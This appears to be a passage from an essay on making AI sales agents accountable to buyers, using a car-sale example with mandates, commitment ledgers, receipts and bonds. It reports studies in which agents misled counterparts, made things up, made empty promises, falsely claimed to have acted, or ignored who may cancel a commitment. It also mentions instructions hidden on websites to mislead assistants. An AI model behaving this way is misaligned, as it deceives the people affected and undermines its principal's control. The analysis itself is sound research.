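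In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, notes about human review failed to restore trust. A label on a single sentence is more informative than those notes, but it might not restore trust either. It would also need a new standard, because AP2 and Verifiable Intent record what a buyer has authorised, not which claims a seller has checked.

Labeling messages with the name of the person who checked them can be unfair to that person. Suppose a car dealer makes a trainee called Tom approve 2,000 messages in an eight-hour day. He would have about fourteen seconds for each, and every mistake would carry the label "Checked by Tom". He would take the blame for a system he can't control, like the pilots in Elish's account of automated systems that fail.

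In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) distinguishes two powers over an agent. The principal can withdraw its mandate, which ends its authority to act for her, and the owner who keeps it running can shut it down. Dias Ferreira holds the principal answerable for what the agent does while the mandate is in force. Tom has neither power, so he should answer only for carelessness in checks he had time to make, and the dealer should answer for the messages.

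### Honesty towards people the agent doesn't work for

For everything that Ana neither approves nor confirms, Ben depends on how the developer trained the model. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, says that Claude should help society and the people it works with or on behalf of, while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". That wording doesn't limit deception to deceiving the people Claude works for. The constitution stresses honesty because people need to be able to trust what AIs say about themselves and about the world, as the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, and Ben needs this at least as much as Ana does.

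The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* addresses the danger that third parties will mislead an assistant, for instance with instructions hidden on a website. Under the spec, the assistant should carefully follow a "chain of command" that settles whose instructions take priority. This is reasonable, since a buyer like Ben would ask for Ana's lowest price if he could give orders to her agent. But the agent can still have a duty to tell Ben the truth, even though it doesn't have to obey him.

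The same document separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. A rule against deceiving Ben would protect him from Ana only if she couldn't switch it off. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to require companies that build and run consumer agents to be loyal to their users. That would protect Ana from a biased selling app, but a perfectly loyal agent might lie for her, so Ben would need a separate rule.

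Developers' rules are already in use, but they don't guarantee what a model will do. In the tests of agents bargaining and planning dinners, models from both companies sometimes misled the other side or made things up.

### Keeping a promise after making it

An agent may mean no harm and still promise something it can't deliver. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or set-up could carry it out. For example, a chatbot that runs only when its user writes to it can't keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow." They tested models on 293 requests of this kind. With no tools and no description of their set-up, four small open models made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of their replies, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model.

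The promise "Ana will hold it until Friday" could also fail because it depends on what Ana does. Tang and colleagues note that one agent can't directly commit another, so a promise about someone else's actions needs a tool that passes the task on. For Ana's agent, such a tool might take down the listing and put the reservation in her calendar. The researchers also tested a checker that rewrites any reply containing an unsupported promise. Compared with instructions about the model's abilities, the checker removed more failures and led to fewer refusals of things the model could have done.

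The agent must then keep track of who can call the promise off. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in simulated office chats. In a typical case, the model promised Alice that it would book a room once the agenda was final, and someone later called the booking off. Only Alice, or someone authorised by her or by the office's policy, could release the model from its promise. When a colleague without that authority told it directly not to book, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%, mostly without asking anyone. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, often made the opposite mistake. When the person it had promised cancelled, it carried out the task anyway in 69% of runs, usually after acknowledging the cancellation a few messages earlier.

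Adding a paragraph of policy on who may cancel a commitment led the larger models to check with the person they had made it to. A ledger, in which the agent records each commitment and whether it is still in force, stopped the opposite mistake in four of the five models tested with it. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of cases correctly with the policy alone and 83% with both. Both additions would help Ben. A message saying that he no longer wants the car might come from a rival buyer, so the agent should ask him before it releases the car.

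### Receipts and challenges

Ben needs his own copy of what the agent told him in case something goes wrong. In AP2, signed receipts refer to each mandate by its hash, a short code calculated from the mandate's text, which changes if anyone alters that text. The parties can later prove what each of them saw, though the specification leaves others to decide how to resolve disputes and how long to keep the evidence. A similar receipt for Ben could contain the agent's messages, their labels and the part of the mandate that covers them. If he resold the car two years later, he could still show where the accident history came from.

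A receipt proves what the agent wrote but not why. The full log might show Ben that the agent wrote "no accidents" without first opening the service record. But the log would also contain Ana's lowest price and other buyers' messages, so he should see only the entries relevant to the claim he disputes.

Loosemore advises public services and businesses to issue a receipt whenever an agent does something important, so that the person it acted for can see what happened and challenge it. Ben needs a channel from the listener to the principal. It could be a button beside each message that shows Ana the disputed sentence and stops the agent from repeating it until she replies. By using the app, she would accept a standing commitment:

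C(Ana, Ben, Ben challenges a claim, Ana supports or withdraws it within 24 hours)

This sets a deadline for the responsibility that Marsili thinks every speaker takes on. If Ana withdraws the claim, the app can send a correction to every buyer who received the claim. Rivals might use the button to disrupt a sale, so only people with a receipt for the message should be able to press it.

### The car sale again

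Suppose Ana's app has all of these features. On Monday she signs a mandate that lets the agent reserve the car for one buyer for up to three days and describe damage only as she has confirmed it. Ben writes on Tuesday.

| When | What happens | What the ledger records | What Ana owes Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Ben asks about accidents and a reservation | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10:05 | The app asks Ana about accidents, and she says there was one in 2022 | Nothing | Nothing |
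| 10:06 | The agent passes this on, labelled "Ana confirmed this" | Create C(Ana, Ben, true, the only accident was in 2022) | Reasons if he asks, and a correction if it is wrong |
| 10:08 | Ben still wants the car, and the agent reserves it until Friday night | Create C(Ana, Ben, true, nobody else gets the car before Saturday) | Keeping the car for him |
| Thursday | Another buyer offers £300 more, and the app asks Ben whether he will release Ana | Release, if he agrees | The same, unless he agrees |
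| Friday | Ben pays and collects the car | Discharge of the reservation | Still answers for the accident history |

Ana becomes answerable for the accident history at 10:06 and for the reservation at 10:08. The reservation binds her even if she hasn't heard of Ben by then, because on Monday she agreed to be bound by any reservation within the mandate. If the agent had tried to reserve the car for two weeks, the app would have blocked the message. If Ana hadn't answered the question about accidents, the agent could have told Ben only that she hadn't confirmed anything, and he could have paid for an inspection.

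In the original story, Ben had no say on Thursday. Now he can refuse to release Ana or bargain over the £300. If the marketplace allows it, he can assign the reservation to his sister. Ana can't simply cancel, because that would violate the marketplace's rules, but the marketplace could release her if, say, a flood ruined the car.

She could still sell it to a neighbour for cash. But the app has told her about the reservation, so she would be breaking a promise she knew about. Ben would have a signed record of it and could demand an explanation that only she can give.

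### Bonds and insurance

Ben might also want the £40 for his train ticket without going to court, and a bond would provide it. Before her agent can make reservations, Ana deposits perhaps £200 with the marketplace, which pays Ben from that deposit if she breaks a reservation. A bond can work even when nobody knows who runs an agent, because the marketplace already holds the money. But Shambaugh wanted the attack taken down, and a deposit couldn't have done that.

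A bond can also discourage lying. The dealer in the earlier example gained $400 by hiding an accident but lost $250 in later sales. Losing a bond of more than $150 as well would make the lie unprofitable. If buyers discover only half of such lies, the dealer's average loss is half the sum of $250 and the bond, so the bond has to exceed $550 to outweigh the $400 gain.

Bonds of that size favour people with money to spare. A £200 bond is 2.5% of the price of Ana's car but a third of the price of a £600 one, whose owner may need the sale to pay the rent. A dealer can post bonds on a hundred cars and treat the occasional loss as a business expense. The marketplace could set the bond as a share of the price, but a small bond on a cheap car might not cover the buyer's losses.

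Insurance avoids tying up money. If one sale in 200 led to a payment of £400, insurance would cost £2 a sale plus the insurer's expenses. But it could make Ana less careful, because someone else would pay for her mistakes, so she might have to pay the first £50 of any claim. AP2 and the identity schemes don't include bonds or insurance, so a marketplace would have to add them. An insurer might charge sellers less if their agents have mandates and keep ledgers, which would give marketplaces a reason to build those features too. Ben could then get his £40 back within days, though he might still want to hear from Ana why she sold the car.
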